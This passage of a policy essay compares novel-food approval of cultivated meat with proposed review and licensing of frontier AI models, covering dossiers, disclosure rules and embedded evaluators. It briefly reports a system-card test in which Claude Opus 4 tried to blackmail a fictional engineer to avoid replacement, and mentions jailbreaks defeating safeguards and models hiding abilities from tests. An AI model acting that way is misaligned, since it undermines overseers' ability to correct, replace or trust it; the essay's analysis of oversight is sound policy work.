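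The Commons committee reaches a similar view from the British experience. AISI sees models early because developers choose to show them. The committee points out that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree. It lists ten gaps in British law, including gaps in safety evidence before release, controls on internal deployment, and powers to restrict or halt a model. It also wants stronger safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse. The committee thinks no single approach is sufficient, so a power to stop a model would accompany a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

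Amodei also wants legislation, although he considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. His November essay has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace frontier development. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

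The speed limit is the most interesting part to compare with food approval because it applies before serious internal use, which is the equivalent of eating the food. None of the American or state arrangements in the table has a gate at that stage.

Amodei's plan has had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off policy, had already responded to Amodei's September call for a slower pace by telling him to go ahead, since Anthropic was the frontier, and to stop pretending that he needed anyone's permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, likewise said that companies were responsible for making AI safe.

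Sacks is right that nothing prevents Anthropic from slowing down. But a company that waits 90 days while its rivals do not may lose its customers to them, and the public is no safer if the rivals' models are equally dangerous. Food firms accept novel food rules fairly calmly because their competitors face the same wait. However, a rule that binds everyone can suit the company that proposes it. Cato warns that an approval agency would invite regulatory capture, in which the industry's leaders end up shaping the rules, and political punishment of companies the president dislikes. Such punishment has seemed more plausible since the Fable episode, but that happened without an approval agency. A statute with published criteria would make it harder.

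Cato's position is therefore closer to the licensing camp's than it first appears. It wants Congress to replace the improvised system with a statutory one that covers only significant risks and lets people challenge decisions. But it rejects a system in which every advanced model is forbidden until an official allows it.

The British government's objection concerns bargaining power. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He feared that Britain might then lose access to the leading models. He said the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He prefers to leave AI to the existing regulators of each sector, and stressed Britain's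 dependence on American systems (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to US tools if Britain creates a new regulator (Constantin, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Singapore has only six million people and makes foreign firms wait for permission, but it is a weak counterexample to Reynolds. Cultivated meat firms had almost nowhere else to sell, and an early approval there was good publicity. Aleph Farms waited nearly four years. Singaporeans lost nothing they would have noticed, because they could buy ordinary beef. An AI developer can sell in the United States from the first day, and British businesses would quickly notice if their competitors had a better model.

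So Reynolds is probably right about a British veto that could hold up a model for months, but not every legal duty necessarily carries the same risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept selling in the EU after its duties began in August 2025, and sending a report before release causes little delay. The EU market is several times larger than the British one, so companies would lose more by leaving it, but the duties are also cheap to meet. Reynolds's argument is much stronger against a licence than against compulsory access for AISI.

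Some history also counts against the fear that strict countries always lose out. Carpenter and Ezell recall that European drug regulators long asked for less evidence than the FDA did, but Europe moved towards the American standard rather than the FDA lowering its own.

### Testing the objections against food

Carpenter and Ezell based their doubts about licensing AI on a comparison with drugs. Comparing AI with cultivated meat instead weakens some of those doubts and strengthens others.

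Food approval is a better guide than drug approval for defining what an AI regulator approves. A drug regulator approves a molecule, which is the same in every tablet. An AI model has no such fixed identity, because other people can train it further or connect it to software that changes what it can do. Cultivated meat is not a single molecule either, so its regulators assess the cell line, growth medium, production process and intended uses together. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model along with its safeguards and the ways customers access it. Under that definition, Fable would have become a different product when it returned to the public with different safeguards.

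Novel food approval is also a better guide than drug approval to making decisions without statistics on harm. Drug trials can show how often a medicine damages the liver, and Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of similar figures for AI as perhaps the most important obstacle to licensing. But regulators have licensed novel foods for decades without such trials, relying on laboratory evidence and a judgement about what people will eat, and FSANZ allowed Vow's quail-cell product on the same basis. Food regulators have a fairly complete list of what can go wrong, chiefly poisons, allergens, microbes and poor nutrition, while the testers of AI models mostly look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Their objection still holds,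 but more because of unknown hazards than because of missing statistics.

Novel food approval is less helpful as a guide to overseeing tests. Carpenter and Ezell note that a company must register a drug under study with the FDA, so the regulator knows the tests are taking place. AI developers run most of their tests in private and document them unevenly. A food firm also does much of its testing before the regulator sees anything, so novel food approval doesn't solve this problem. Bank supervision is a better example. Government agencies in the US employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would do something like their work on a very small scale.

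The comparison with food becomes misleading for misuse. Doctors don't control the use of food or AI. Food approval still works because regulators allow only foods that anybody can safely buy without supervision. Quail easily meets that standard because even a malicious customer can do little harm with it. The standard would be extremely strict for a frontier model, since one user in a million may want to build a weapon. A regulator that applied it honestly might allow the public only a restricted version and reserve the full model for customers whose identity the developer has checked.

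Enforcement is the other major obstacle in Carpenter and Ezell's conclusion, and the food precedent makes it look easier than it would be for AI. Cultivated chicken costs more to make than ordinary chicken, so nobody has much reason to sell it illegally, and probably no one has made a determined effort to evade Singapore's ban. An unlicensed model could be very valuable to its owner, and people can download it from a country with no rules. Large training runs are hard to hide, but detecting them doesn't stop a foreign developer that operates openly.

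### Whether the consultation is worth copying

The FDA's consultation is the closest legal equivalent in food regulation to the American review of AI models. Both are voluntary and take place before sale, and both leave the company to decide whether to sell the product. Whether the consultation is a good template depends on the pressures that make voluntary review work, and most of them are weaker for AI.

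A restaurant wants cultivated chicken to be safe because its own customers will eat it. A bank that buys access to a model cares whether the model leaks its data or makes costly mistakes, but it has much less reason to care whether another customer uses the model to design a virus, because the victims would be strangers to both the bank and the developer. Insurers and courts only partly make up for this. The law on a developer's liability for its users' crimes is unsettled, and damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little.

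AI has no equivalent of the USDA inspection, and no general federal law makes it illegal to release an unsafe model, as it is to sell unsafe food. AI developers, like food companies, want a good reputation with the reviewer, perhaps even more so because a large developer releases several models a year. Procurement could add another pressure. WilmerHale expects that parts of the June order may appear in government contracts and in cybersecurity guidance for particular industries, and a developer that wants federal customers would then have to take part.

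For most models this may be enough, provided the government copies more than the voluntary part of the food procedure. It could publish the criteria and a summary of each evaluation, as the FDA publishes its memos, and withhold only the test questions and any details that would help an attacker. It could also ask Congress for an ordinary recall power, which would let it act on a new jailbreak without stretching export law.

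The consultation is the wrong template for the few models whose test results suggest they could help an ordinary person kill thousands, because a recall would come too late and private pressures are weakest in these cases. A narrow veto would suit these models better. It would be triggered by published levels of dangerous ability, and any refusal would come with written reasons and could be appealed quickly to a court. Reviewers would have the power to refuse, as Singapore's do, but all other models would still be presumed free to go on sale. This would also meet most of Cato's complaints about how the White House handled Fable.

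The United States would have to pass such a law for it to do much good, because American companies build many of the models it would cover and Britain has little power over them. Its prospects are uncertain. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for Cato after the November elections, Londono (2026) finds support for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress. But the president prefers light regulation and can veto any bill, and Londono hopes that this will produce a modest law.

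## What the applicant submits and who checks it

Reviewers depend on what the firm shows them, whether they can refuse a product or only comment on it. For a novel food, the applicant submits a file of evidence called a dossier. AI developers also write long safety documents, but they mostly choose the contents themselves, and outsiders often test the models instead of checking the developer's tests.

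Singapore and the EU both publish guidance on what a cultivated meat dossier should contain. The Singapore Food Agency, which last updated its requirements in March 2025, accepts any organised format accompanied by a checklist. For the EU, *Guidance on the scientific requirements for an application for authorisation* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules that EFSA has applied since February 2025. An EU applicant must always cover the food's identity, production, composition, specifications and expected intake, and needs a scientific reason for leaving out new data on anything else, such as toxicology.

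### The parts of a dossier

Reviewers first need to know what they are assessing. Turck and colleagues ask for the animal's scientific name, health and origin, the tissue the cells came from, and evidence that an established cell line is what the firm says it is. Eat Just's chicken is easy to identify because its cells come from a line in a public collection, and the Singapore Food Agency gives the line's catalogue number in its list of approved foods. It can be less obvious what counts as the product. EFSA assesses the novel material before the firm adds ordinary ingredients, while Singapore approved Aleph Farms' steak as a finished product.

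For the cell line, firms describe how they selected and banked the cells, test them for viruses and other infectious agents, and compare cells from the beginning and end of production to find changes that occurred as they multiplied. A genetic change matters to a food reviewer only if it makes the cells produce something harmful, so Singapore lets applicants narrow their search to harmful substances. They review the scientific literature for those known in that species, and either screen the genome against databases of toxins and allergens or measure how the harvested cells differ from the starting ones. They then test the food for the substances they identified.

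The applicant lists every component of the culture medium and its purity, and shows for each substance either that washing removes it from the meat or that the residue is harmless. Growth factors, the proteins that signal cells to divide, need particular care because some of them also act in the human body. For insulin-like growth factor 1, for example, the SFA wants to know whether cooking destroys it, whether the body absorbs it, and whether people who eat more dairy products, which naturally contain it, have more of it in their blood.

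Applicants describe the production process so that reviewers can see where something could go wrong. The description includes a flow chart, the critical control points, and what staff do when a measurement is outside its limits. Both regulators want test results from batches made at a scale that represents commercial production. A firm that tested meat from a 200-litre tank would have to explain why a 20,000-litre tank gives the same product.

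The composition data cover what is in the food, from protein and water to heavy metals and bacteria. The measured amounts should add up to nearly the whole weight, and Turck and colleagues want the unidentified remainder to be as small as possible. The firm uses these results to propose specifications, which are limits the food must meet. Eat Just aims for fewer than 10,000 colony-forming units of bacteria per gram and has a rejection limit of 30,000. Limits vary between similar foods. Singapore's limit for lead is twenty times stricter for Suprême's duck than for Vital Meat's chicken. Lead is no more dangerous in duck, so the difference probably reflects what each firm proposed.

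To judge risk, reviewers also need an estimate of how much people will eat. EFSA asks for average and high daily intakes in each age group, where "high" means the level only 5% of people exceed. Nobody has survey data on cultivated chicken, so the firm uses figures for ordinary chicken. If children are likely to eat a food meant for adults, the safety data must cover children too.

Toxicology deals with harm from eating the food over months or years. The applicant begins with published research. Researchers then test whether the food damages DNA in bacteria and cell cultures, and often run a 90-day feeding study, usually in rats. They look for the highest dose that causes no harm and normally divide it by 200 to allow for differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the study's short length.

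This method works well for an additive but badly for meat. A 60-kilogram person who eats 100 grams a day takes in about 1.7 grams per kilogram of body weight. To show a 200-fold margin, a 300-gram rat would have to eat 100 grams a day, about five times its normal diet. The SFA therefore advises firms to focus on specific substances of concern in the food. Scientists also do not agree on how to test cell-cultured food for DNA damage, so EFSA decides case by case.

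The allergy assessment compares the food's proteins with known allergens. If any look similar, the firm may test whether antibodies in the blood of allergic people react to them. Someone allergic to ordinary chicken should expect to react to cultivated chicken, and the firm can state this on the label. It is harder to tell whether cells grown in a tank make proteins that ordinary chicken lacks.

EFSA also has sections on nutrition, how the body absorbs and breaks down the food, and stability in storage. Singapore doesn't ask for shelf-life data with the application, but firms must have it ready once the food is approved.

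### Why reviewers can rely on a firm's own evidence

The applicant produces or pays for nearly all of this evidence and wants to sell the food. Food regulators have several rules to deal with this conflict of interest.

The applicant must prove that the food is safe, so missing evidence counts against the application. It must also submit everything it has that bears on safety. The Singapore Food Agency and EFSA use almost the same words to require data "both in favour and not in favour" of the food. EFSA also requires applicants to list the databases and search terms they used to find published studies, so that a reviewer can repeat the search and see what the applicant left out.

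Tests should come from laboratories that an independent body has accredited as competent. A laboratory's accreditation may cover some foods and not others, because a laboratory that reliably measures lead in vegetables may not do so in meat, where fat and protein can interfere. When a laboratory uses a method on a food outside its accreditation, EFSA treats the method as in-house, and the applicant must supply the full procedure and evidence that the method works. A chemist can obtain such evidence by adding a known amount of lead to a sample and checking that the method finds it. Singapore also accepts in-house methods if it can examine their details and validation results.

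Laboratories must state the smallest amount that a method can detect and the smallest it can measure reliably, because "not detected" means little if the method is crude. Suppose a laboratory finds no trace of a solvent using a method that can reliably measure down to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. In the SFA's calculation, the firm assumes that the food contains 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Someone who eats 200 grams a day would then get 0.002 milligrams of solvent daily, and the firm must show that this is within the accepted safe intake.

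Finally, EFSA normally wants data from at least five independently produced batches. Singapore sets no number but notes that firms typically provide data from three or five. If one batch in ten had some fault, five random batches would all look fine 59% of the time, and three would 73% of the time. The tests are therefore better evidence that a firm can make the same product repeatedly than that contamination will never happen. Singapore expects firms to control contamination through checks during production.

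### Notifying studies before they begin

A dishonest firm could meet all these standards and still mislead the regulator by running ten studies and submitting the best three. The duty to disclose unfavourable data forbids this, but it is hard to enforce for studies the regulator doesn't know about. Since 27 March 2021, the EU has therefore kept a database of studies that firms carry out to support applications.

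Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), requires firms to notify EFSA of each study's title, scope, laboratory, starting date and planned completion date. The European Parliament and Council added the article through *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), partly in response to a citizens' campaign about the weedkiller glyphosate.

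The article requires only that firms notify EFSA of their studies "without delay". The requirement to notify before a study starts comes from EFSA's practical rules, which the article requires EFSA to write. The database still accepts a late entry, but the firm must justify the delay when it applies for approval (EFSA, 2021).

Laboratories in the EU must also report the studies that firms commission from them, so a firm can hide one only if the laboratory breaks the law too. This cross-check doesn't cover most laboratories outside the EU, including those in Great Britain.

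An application is invalid if it relies on a study that was never notified or omits a notified study, unless the firm has a good reason. The firm can reapply, but the authorities will not begin checking the new application for another six months. If EFSA finds during its assessment that study data are missing, it suspends its deadline until six months after the firm supplies them. A firm can withdraw a notification, for example because it cancelled the study, but the record stays in the database and the firm must explain the withdrawal when it applies.

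Research that is not meant to support an application is exempt from notification, and EFSA keeps notifications confidential until it receives an application. A firm that drops a product after an alarming result may therefore never have to reveal the result. This is tolerable for food because nobody will eat the product.

EU law adds two checks. EFSA publishes the non-confidential part of each application and asks the public whether other relevant studies exist. In exceptional cases, when results conflict or cause serious controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study of its own.

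### British reviewers at work

In February 2026 the UK's Advisory Committee on Novel Foods and Processes, independent experts who advise the Food Standards Agency, read an application for cultivated duck for the first time. The committee found gaps under ten headings: identity, production process, composition, stability, proposed uses, specifications, absorption and metabolism, toxicology, nutrition and allergenicity (ACNFP, 2026). An application for cultivated chicken, also new to the committee, had gaps under the same ten. The committee told its secretariat to ask both applicants for more information.

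A gap could be anything from an unclear sentence to a missing study, so this may be less serious than it sounds. Singapore had approved Vital Meat's chicken four months earlier and approved Suprême's duck two months later. The British applications probably concern the same products. If so, the firms may have given Singapore a fuller file, or the British committee may be harder to satisfy. Either way, the applicants had to answer before the review could continue.

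The committee still uses EFSA's 2016 guidance. It examined the 2024 version and thought some parts had improved, but it kept the older one for now because the two differ in some areas. A firm that applies in both Britain and the EU therefore has to follow both versions.

The same meeting gives some idea of how stretched regulators are. The ACNFP summary lists nine items that the committee considered in two days, including three genetically modified crops and a food made from the fungus *Rhizomucor pusillus*. The committee was reviewing the fungus for the fourth time, almost two years after Singapore had approved a food made from the same species.

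To learn faster, the FSA received £1.6 million from the government for a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator works closely with selected firms while it develops its approach to a new product. Eight firms joined in early 2025. They show the FSA how they make and test their products, and the FSA uses what it learns to write guidance. The firms still need authorisation before they can sell to the public. The FSA aimed to complete two full safety assessments within two years.

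If a specialist costs £80,000 a year including overheads, £1.6 million pays for about ten people for those two years. By comparison, the government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). This difference is probably largely because AISI runs its own experiments, while the FSA's specialists mainly review the results of experiments done by others.

### What the public can read

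The FDA posts a firm's safety file alongside its own memo, as it did for Upside. Together they are the most readable record of a cultivated meat review. The firm puts its trade secrets in a confidential appendix that FDA staff can read.

Until 2026, Singapore left it to firms to announce their approvals. The first list of approved novel foods came out on 17 March 2026, and by July it had 17 entries. An entry gives the cells' origin, a short account of the production process, and the specifications, but not the studies that persuaded the SFA. Vow's growth medium is listed only as "proprietary". The SFA does not share confidential information outside the agency without the firm's consent, though it encourages firms to publish whatever is not commercially sensitive.

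In the EU, the regulator has more control over secrecy. EFSA must publish the studies that support an application, except for any parts it agrees to keep confidential at the firm's request.

### How AI developers report on their models

The closest equivalent to a dossier for a frontier model is a system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its abilities, safeguards and test results. Some developers also write risk reports, which assess the danger from their models more broadly and can include models used inside the company.

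A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A developer might claim that its model will not help an amateur build a biological weapon. It would divide this into smaller claims, perhaps that the model lacks certain knowledge and that its safeguards block dangerous requests. It would give evidence for each, so a critic could challenge a particular claim. A food dossier makes a similar argument, but its standard headings make it harder for an applicant to skip an awkward step.

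Developers publish some unfavourable results voluntarily. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that, in a staged test, the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. But readers cannot know which other tests the company ran. They also cannot easily compare system cards, because each developer chooses its own tests and may change them between models.

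European rules come somewhat closer to requiring a dossier. Signatories of the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report that must describe the model and include the outside evaluators' reports, though the public usually doesn't see the full report. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

### Reviewers who run the tests

AI evaluators often run their own tests, whereas food regulators mostly read the evidence applicants submit. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and the American institute found that known jailbreaks usually got past the model's safeguards. Reviewers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission,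 much as a food inspector can buy a chicken in a shop and test it. In 2025 CAISI downloaded and tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A government can sensibly run the tests itself when no accredited laboratory can do so and nobody has agreed on the method. This also keeps the developer from choosing which results the reviewer sees. But an outside tester usually has limited time and access, and learns only about the abilities it thinks to test. The developer has worked with the model for months and may know of a problem the tester would never find. A government that relies only on its own tests therefore loses the main benefit of a dossier, which is that the applicant must reveal what it knows.

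Embedded assessors might combine the two approaches. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR seems independent, since it was quite critical when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports that month.

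OpenAI described similar agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026): METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The breadth of access matters more than the number of assessors. Someone with an employee's access may come across a worrying test that the developer left out of its report, while an assessor who sees only the material for one agreed topic probably will not. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore the better substitute for the EU's database of studies, although it depends on the company continuing to offer it. Both companies also decide what to redact, but a government reviewer could make that decision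 instead, as EFSA does.

People who help a company improve its tests may go easy on the results. EFSA staff who advise a firm before it applies are not allowed to assess that application. They also refuse to comment on the design of a planned study, and a firm can normally ask for general advice only twice. Singapore is less strict and invites firms to discuss parts of the dossier as they write them. AI companies and governments need similar discussions because the methods are so new, but whoever helps design a test should not judge whether the model passed.

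### Which rules AI could adopt now

Most parts of a food dossier have a rough equivalent for AI, and developers already have much of the information.

| Part of a food dossier | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model | Could developers supply it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact model version, its safeguards and the software connected to it | Yes |
| Cell line | Any earlier models it was built from or learned from | Yes |
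| Culture medium | Training data, including what the developer filtered out | Yes, in summary |
| Production process | Stages of training, and anything that went wrong | Yes |
| Composition | Results on tests of general ability | Yes, though the tests soon become too easy |
| Specifications | Limits the developer promises to keep, such as how often jailbreaks succeed | Partly |
| Use and intake | Who has access, for which tasks, and how long the model works unsupervised | Partly |
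| Toxicology | Tests of help with weapons or cyberattacks, and of acting against its operators | Partly, without agreed methods |
| Allergenicity | Effects on especially vulnerable users, such as children | Only to a small extent |

Requiring the same sections in every report would add little work for developers and make the reports much easier to compare. A developer could still leave a section empty, but it would have to say why, as an EFSA applicant does.

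Lawmakers could also adopt the duty to disclose unfavourable results now, because it doesn't require agreement about how to test a model. California's SB 53 already forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Prosecuting a company for staying silent about a test is harder, so a law should explicitly require developers to report every result relevant to the dangers in question.

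Prior notification could work too, with some changes. Developers test many versions of a model during training, sometimes several times a day, so a notice about each test wouldn't be useful. They could instead notify the government of the main tests they plan to use to justify a release, who will run them, and what result they would consider dangerous. EFSA doesn't ask for a danger threshold in advance, but one would be useful for AI because a company under pressure to release may be tempted to change the threshold after seeing the result. Outside evaluators could file matching notices, as European laboratories do.

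Two details of the EU's rule would not suit AI. The notices should not stay secret until a developer applies to release a model, because a company may use a dangerous model internally and never apply. They could go to AISI or CAISI, which could act on them at once even if they were not published. Fines would also be more practical than the EU's penalties, because without a licensing system there is no application to reject, and a six-month wait would often outlast a model's time at the frontier.

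Accreditation and pass marks will have to wait until tests are validated. An accreditor cannot check whether a laboratory performs a test properly until experts agree on how to perform it. But reviewers could already apply the food rule for in-house methods, under which a developer submits its procedure and its evidence that the test works. The developer could, for example, train a model to hide an ability and see whether the test uncovers it, much as a laboratory checks a lead test by adding lead to a food sample. Researchers have begun doing this with small models.

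Developers could also report something like a detection limit. A model's failure to write a working cyberattack is weak evidence if testers gave it ten minutes and no tools, and much better evidence if skilled people spent weeks trying to get it to succeed. If a test is too weak to rule out a dangerous ability, reviewers could follow Singapore's approach to undetected solvents and assume the model has as much of the ability as the test could have missed.

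Repeated testing is easier for a model than for meat. A firm may need weeks to grow another batch of cells, but a tester can send a model the same request a thousand times in an afternoon. If its safeguards hold every time, they probably fail on that request less than 0.3% of the time. A pass mark would still be misleading today, mainly because this is weak evidence about other requests, and an attacker, unlike bacteria in a steel tank, will keep rewording a request until one version works.

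## Judging safety by comparison with a familiar product

Even a complete and honest dossier can leave a reviewer unsure whether a food is safe enough, because no food is perfectly safe. Raw chicken sometimes carries *Salmonella*, and shops still sell it. Regulators therefore judge cultivated meat against a comparator, a familiar food whose risks people already accept. AI developers make a similar argument when they defend a new model by pointing to models already on the market, but those models are a much less stable comparator than chicken.

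### How the FDA judged Upside's chicken

Upside Foods sent the FDA its file in October 2021 and amended it four times before the agency completed the consultation in November 2022. The FDA explained its reasoning in a memo, *Cell Culture Consultation (CCC) 000002, Cultured Gallus gallus cell material* (Fasano, 2022). The agency had no questions about Upside's conclusion that its chicken cells are "as safe as comparable foods produced by other methods". *FDA Completes First Consultation for an Animal Cell-Cultured Food* (Carvajal, 2022), a lawyer's note on the decision, calls this a standard of "comparable safety".

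The FDA also looked for any substance or microbe that would adulterate the food and make it illegal to sell, and found no reason to expect one. The FDA judges adulteration by looking at the food alone, so a firm could not excuse a poisonous residue by pointing to the risks of ordinary chicken.

Upside chose meat from a chicken carcass as the comparator. Most analyses used skinless breast, but some used ground chicken, leg muscle or leg skin. A firm could make its product look better by picking an unusual cut, so reviewers have to examine the choice of comparator as closely as the data.

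### Hazards at each production step

Much of the memo is a hazard analysis. Upside listed what could go wrong at each step and how it would prevent or detect each problem, and the FDA looked for gaps. The table gives the main entries.

| Production step | What could go wrong | Upside's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Taking cells from a chicken or egg | Sick animal, wrong species, contaminated serum or enzymes | Health records, antibiotics, supplier checks, tests |
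| Establishing the cell line | Side effects of making cells divide indefinitely, leftover DNA from genetic engineering | Genetic sequencing, monitoring of growth, safety assessment of the inserted gene |
| Freezing the cell bank | Mix-up with another cell line, bacteria or viruses | Genetic test of species, tests for microbes and viruses |
| Growing the cells and maturing them into tissue | Microbes that enter during transfers, ingredients of the medium that build up in the cells | Sterile procedures, monitoring, safety assessment of each ingredient |
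| Harvest | Residues of the medium, heavy metals, substances from the vessel walls | Washing, limits on contaminants, approved vessel materials |

Upside screens most broadly for microbes in the master cell bank, the source of all later cells. An outside laboratory tests it for bacteria such as *Listeria* and *Salmonella*, for bird viruses that can infect people, and for mammalian viruses that can infect bird cells and might come from cow serum or a pig enzyme. Upside tests the later working banks only for sterility and for *Mycoplasma*, a common contaminant of cell cultures, because these banks are grown from the tested stock under sterile conditions.

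Many failures in cell culture would also become obvious. The FDA noted that a virus in the culture would slow or kill the cells, so the batch would probably fail before it became food. AI developers don't get the same warning about misuse, because the ability to find software flaws makes a model more useful to ordinary customers as well as to criminals.

Upside then analysed material from three nonconsecutive production runs. Consecutive runs might share a delivery of medium or a freshly cleaned tank, so spacing them out gives a fairer idea of how much the product varies. The laboratory found no microbes or viruses, and heavy metals were below levels of concern.

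For future batches, Upside set a limit of fewer than 100 colony-forming units of bacteria per gram, a hundredth of the level Eat Just aims for in Singapore. It tests the finished product for *Salmonella* only if the total count exceeds that limit. This rule is reasonable for a nearly sterile food, although a 25-gram sample just under the limit could contain almost 2,500 bacteria of unknown kinds.

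### Growth factors

The growth factors that Upside adds to its medium also occur in chicken sold in shops, except in a version of the process that relies on cow serum. Upside counts two proteins as the same if they have the same function or nearly the same structure, even if one comes from a cow and the other from a bird.

Upside measured growth factors in its own cells and in store-bought chicken, both raw and cooked. The ranges overlapped in the raw samples, with some sign that freshly harvested cells contained more. Upside explained that these proteins break down over time and that store-bought chicken has had longer to age. After cooking, the laboratory typically found no growth factors in either food.

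The FDA therefore didn't have to settle whether the raw cells contain more growth factors. If cooking destroys these proteins in both foods, a somewhat higher starting level makes little difference once the food is cooked. Upside also cited published research that growth factors have no effect when swallowed, which addresses the risk from undercooked chicken. The measurements are the weakest part of the case because there were few samples and the detailed data are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much higher the levels in the raw cells might be.

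### The inserted gene

TERT is part of an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which otherwise shorten until the cell stops dividing. Upside inserted an extra, always-active copy of the chicken's own TERT gene into one of its cell lines. The firm identified where the gene was inserted and how many copies there were, and checked that no antibiotic resistance genes remained from the engineering.

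This gene raises a worry because human tumours often switch on the same enzyme. The FDA reasoned that the cells die soon after harvest, that cooking breaks them up and disables the protein, and that digestion breaks down whatever is left. Even an intact TERT protein could not work in the diner's gut, because it functions only as part of a complete enzyme inside the nucleus of a living cell. The agency knew of no mechanism by which dead, cooked and digested cells could make a person's own cells multiply.

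This is a strong argument because each step alone would remove most of the danger. It also hardly depends on a comparison with ordinary chicken. Ordinary chicken muscle makes some TERT, but the FDA's reasoning would hold even if it made none.

AI developers can't keep a model's dangerous knowledge from users as reliably as cooking makes some toxic foods safe, because attackers can keep rewording their requests.

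The FDA used the same standard four months later for Good Meat, whose cells had become able to divide indefinitely without an inserted gene. Overbey (2023) notes in *Cell Culture Consultation (CCC) 000001, Cultured Gallus gallus cell material* that the collection supplying the cells sells them for laboratory research only, and that its product sheet rules out human consumption. Good Meat replied that its own safety tests on the adapted cells made the disclaimer irrelevant. The FDA judged the evidence about the cells rather than the disclaimer, and ended the consultation with no questions.

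### Where the chicken was different

Upside's cells resembled chicken in their protein and amino acids. They contained more folate, cholesterol and phosphorus than chicken, and more iron and potassium when Upside grew them without serum. The extra folate is there because dividing cells need it to make DNA. The FDA considered whether Upside was fortifying the food inappropriately and concluded that it wasn't. Fasano notes that the folate level was much lower than the amounts of folic acid the agency lets manufacturers add to some foods.

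All the levels were within the range found in commonly eaten foods, which meant the FDA had changed the comparator from chicken to food in general. That is fair for nutrients, because people eat a mixed diet and many get far more folate from spinach or liver than from any chicken. It would be a poor argument for a toxin, which isn't acceptable in chicken just because another food contains as much. The FDA did not think Upside's safety conclusion needed an exact match with chicken, and it declined to treat the batch data as definitive nutritional information.

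### Substantial equivalence and its critics

An argument over genetically modified crops in the 1990s helps explain the FDA's caution about exact matches. Henry Miller, a former head of the FDA's biotechnology office, defended the idea of judging safety by comparison with a familiar product. He traced its history to 1986, when experts at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on how to think about the risks of modified organisms (Miller 1999). In 1990 a committee of the UN's food and health agencies recommended judging modified foods mainly by comparing their composition with that of their natural predecessors. According to edie, the committee wanted further tests only where the differences were important.

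The best-known form of this approach is "substantial equivalence", from the OECD's 1993 report on foods from modern biotechnology. If a new food is substantially equivalent to an existing one, regulators can treat it the same way with respect to safety.

In October 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticised substantial equivalence in the journal *Nature*. They argued that scientists could not reliably predict a food's toxic effects from its chemical composition. People had studied the chemistry and flavour of grapes for centuries and still did not understand how a grape's genes produce its flavour. The link between genes, composition and toxicity was no clearer, so a modified plant could match its parent on every measured substance and still contain something harmful that nobody had measured. They called substantial equivalence "a pseudo-scientific concept" that hid a commercial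 and political judgement, a phrase quoted in a press report on the website of IATP, an American farm policy institute. They wanted much stricter testing.

Defenders replied angrily, calling the criticism "short-sighted, ill-informed and ill-advised" (Porter, *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated*). Scientists including Derek Burke, a former chairman of the British novel foods committee, told Reuters (1999) that the commentary was flawed. Miller thought the critics had misunderstood the term and overlooked the rules that already applied to all new foods.

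The critics were right that a comparison of composition can only cover the substances chemists choose to measure. But regulators could still use the comparison to find differences worth testing, without treating a match as proof of safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted that view in 2003. Under its guideline on genetically modified plants, substantial equivalence is the starting point for a safety assessment and cannot replace one.

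The FDA handled Upside's chicken in much the same way. The comparison turned up extra folate and possibly extra growth factors, and a separate argument then addressed each difference. The critics' objection is also weaker for chicken than for crops. Many plants make toxins to defend themselves, and a genetic change could raise the amount, but Upside pointed out that animals people traditionally eat carry no dormant genes for making toxins.

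Their objection is stronger for AI. Two models with the same scores on standard tests may behave very differently on requests the tests did not cover, and developers understand how training affects a model's behaviour about as poorly as scientists in 1999 understood how genes affect toxicity.

### Other models as the baseline

The AI version of the argument uses marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The three leading American developers all use some kind of baseline in their safety frameworks, where they promise to test for dangerous abilities and respond to them.

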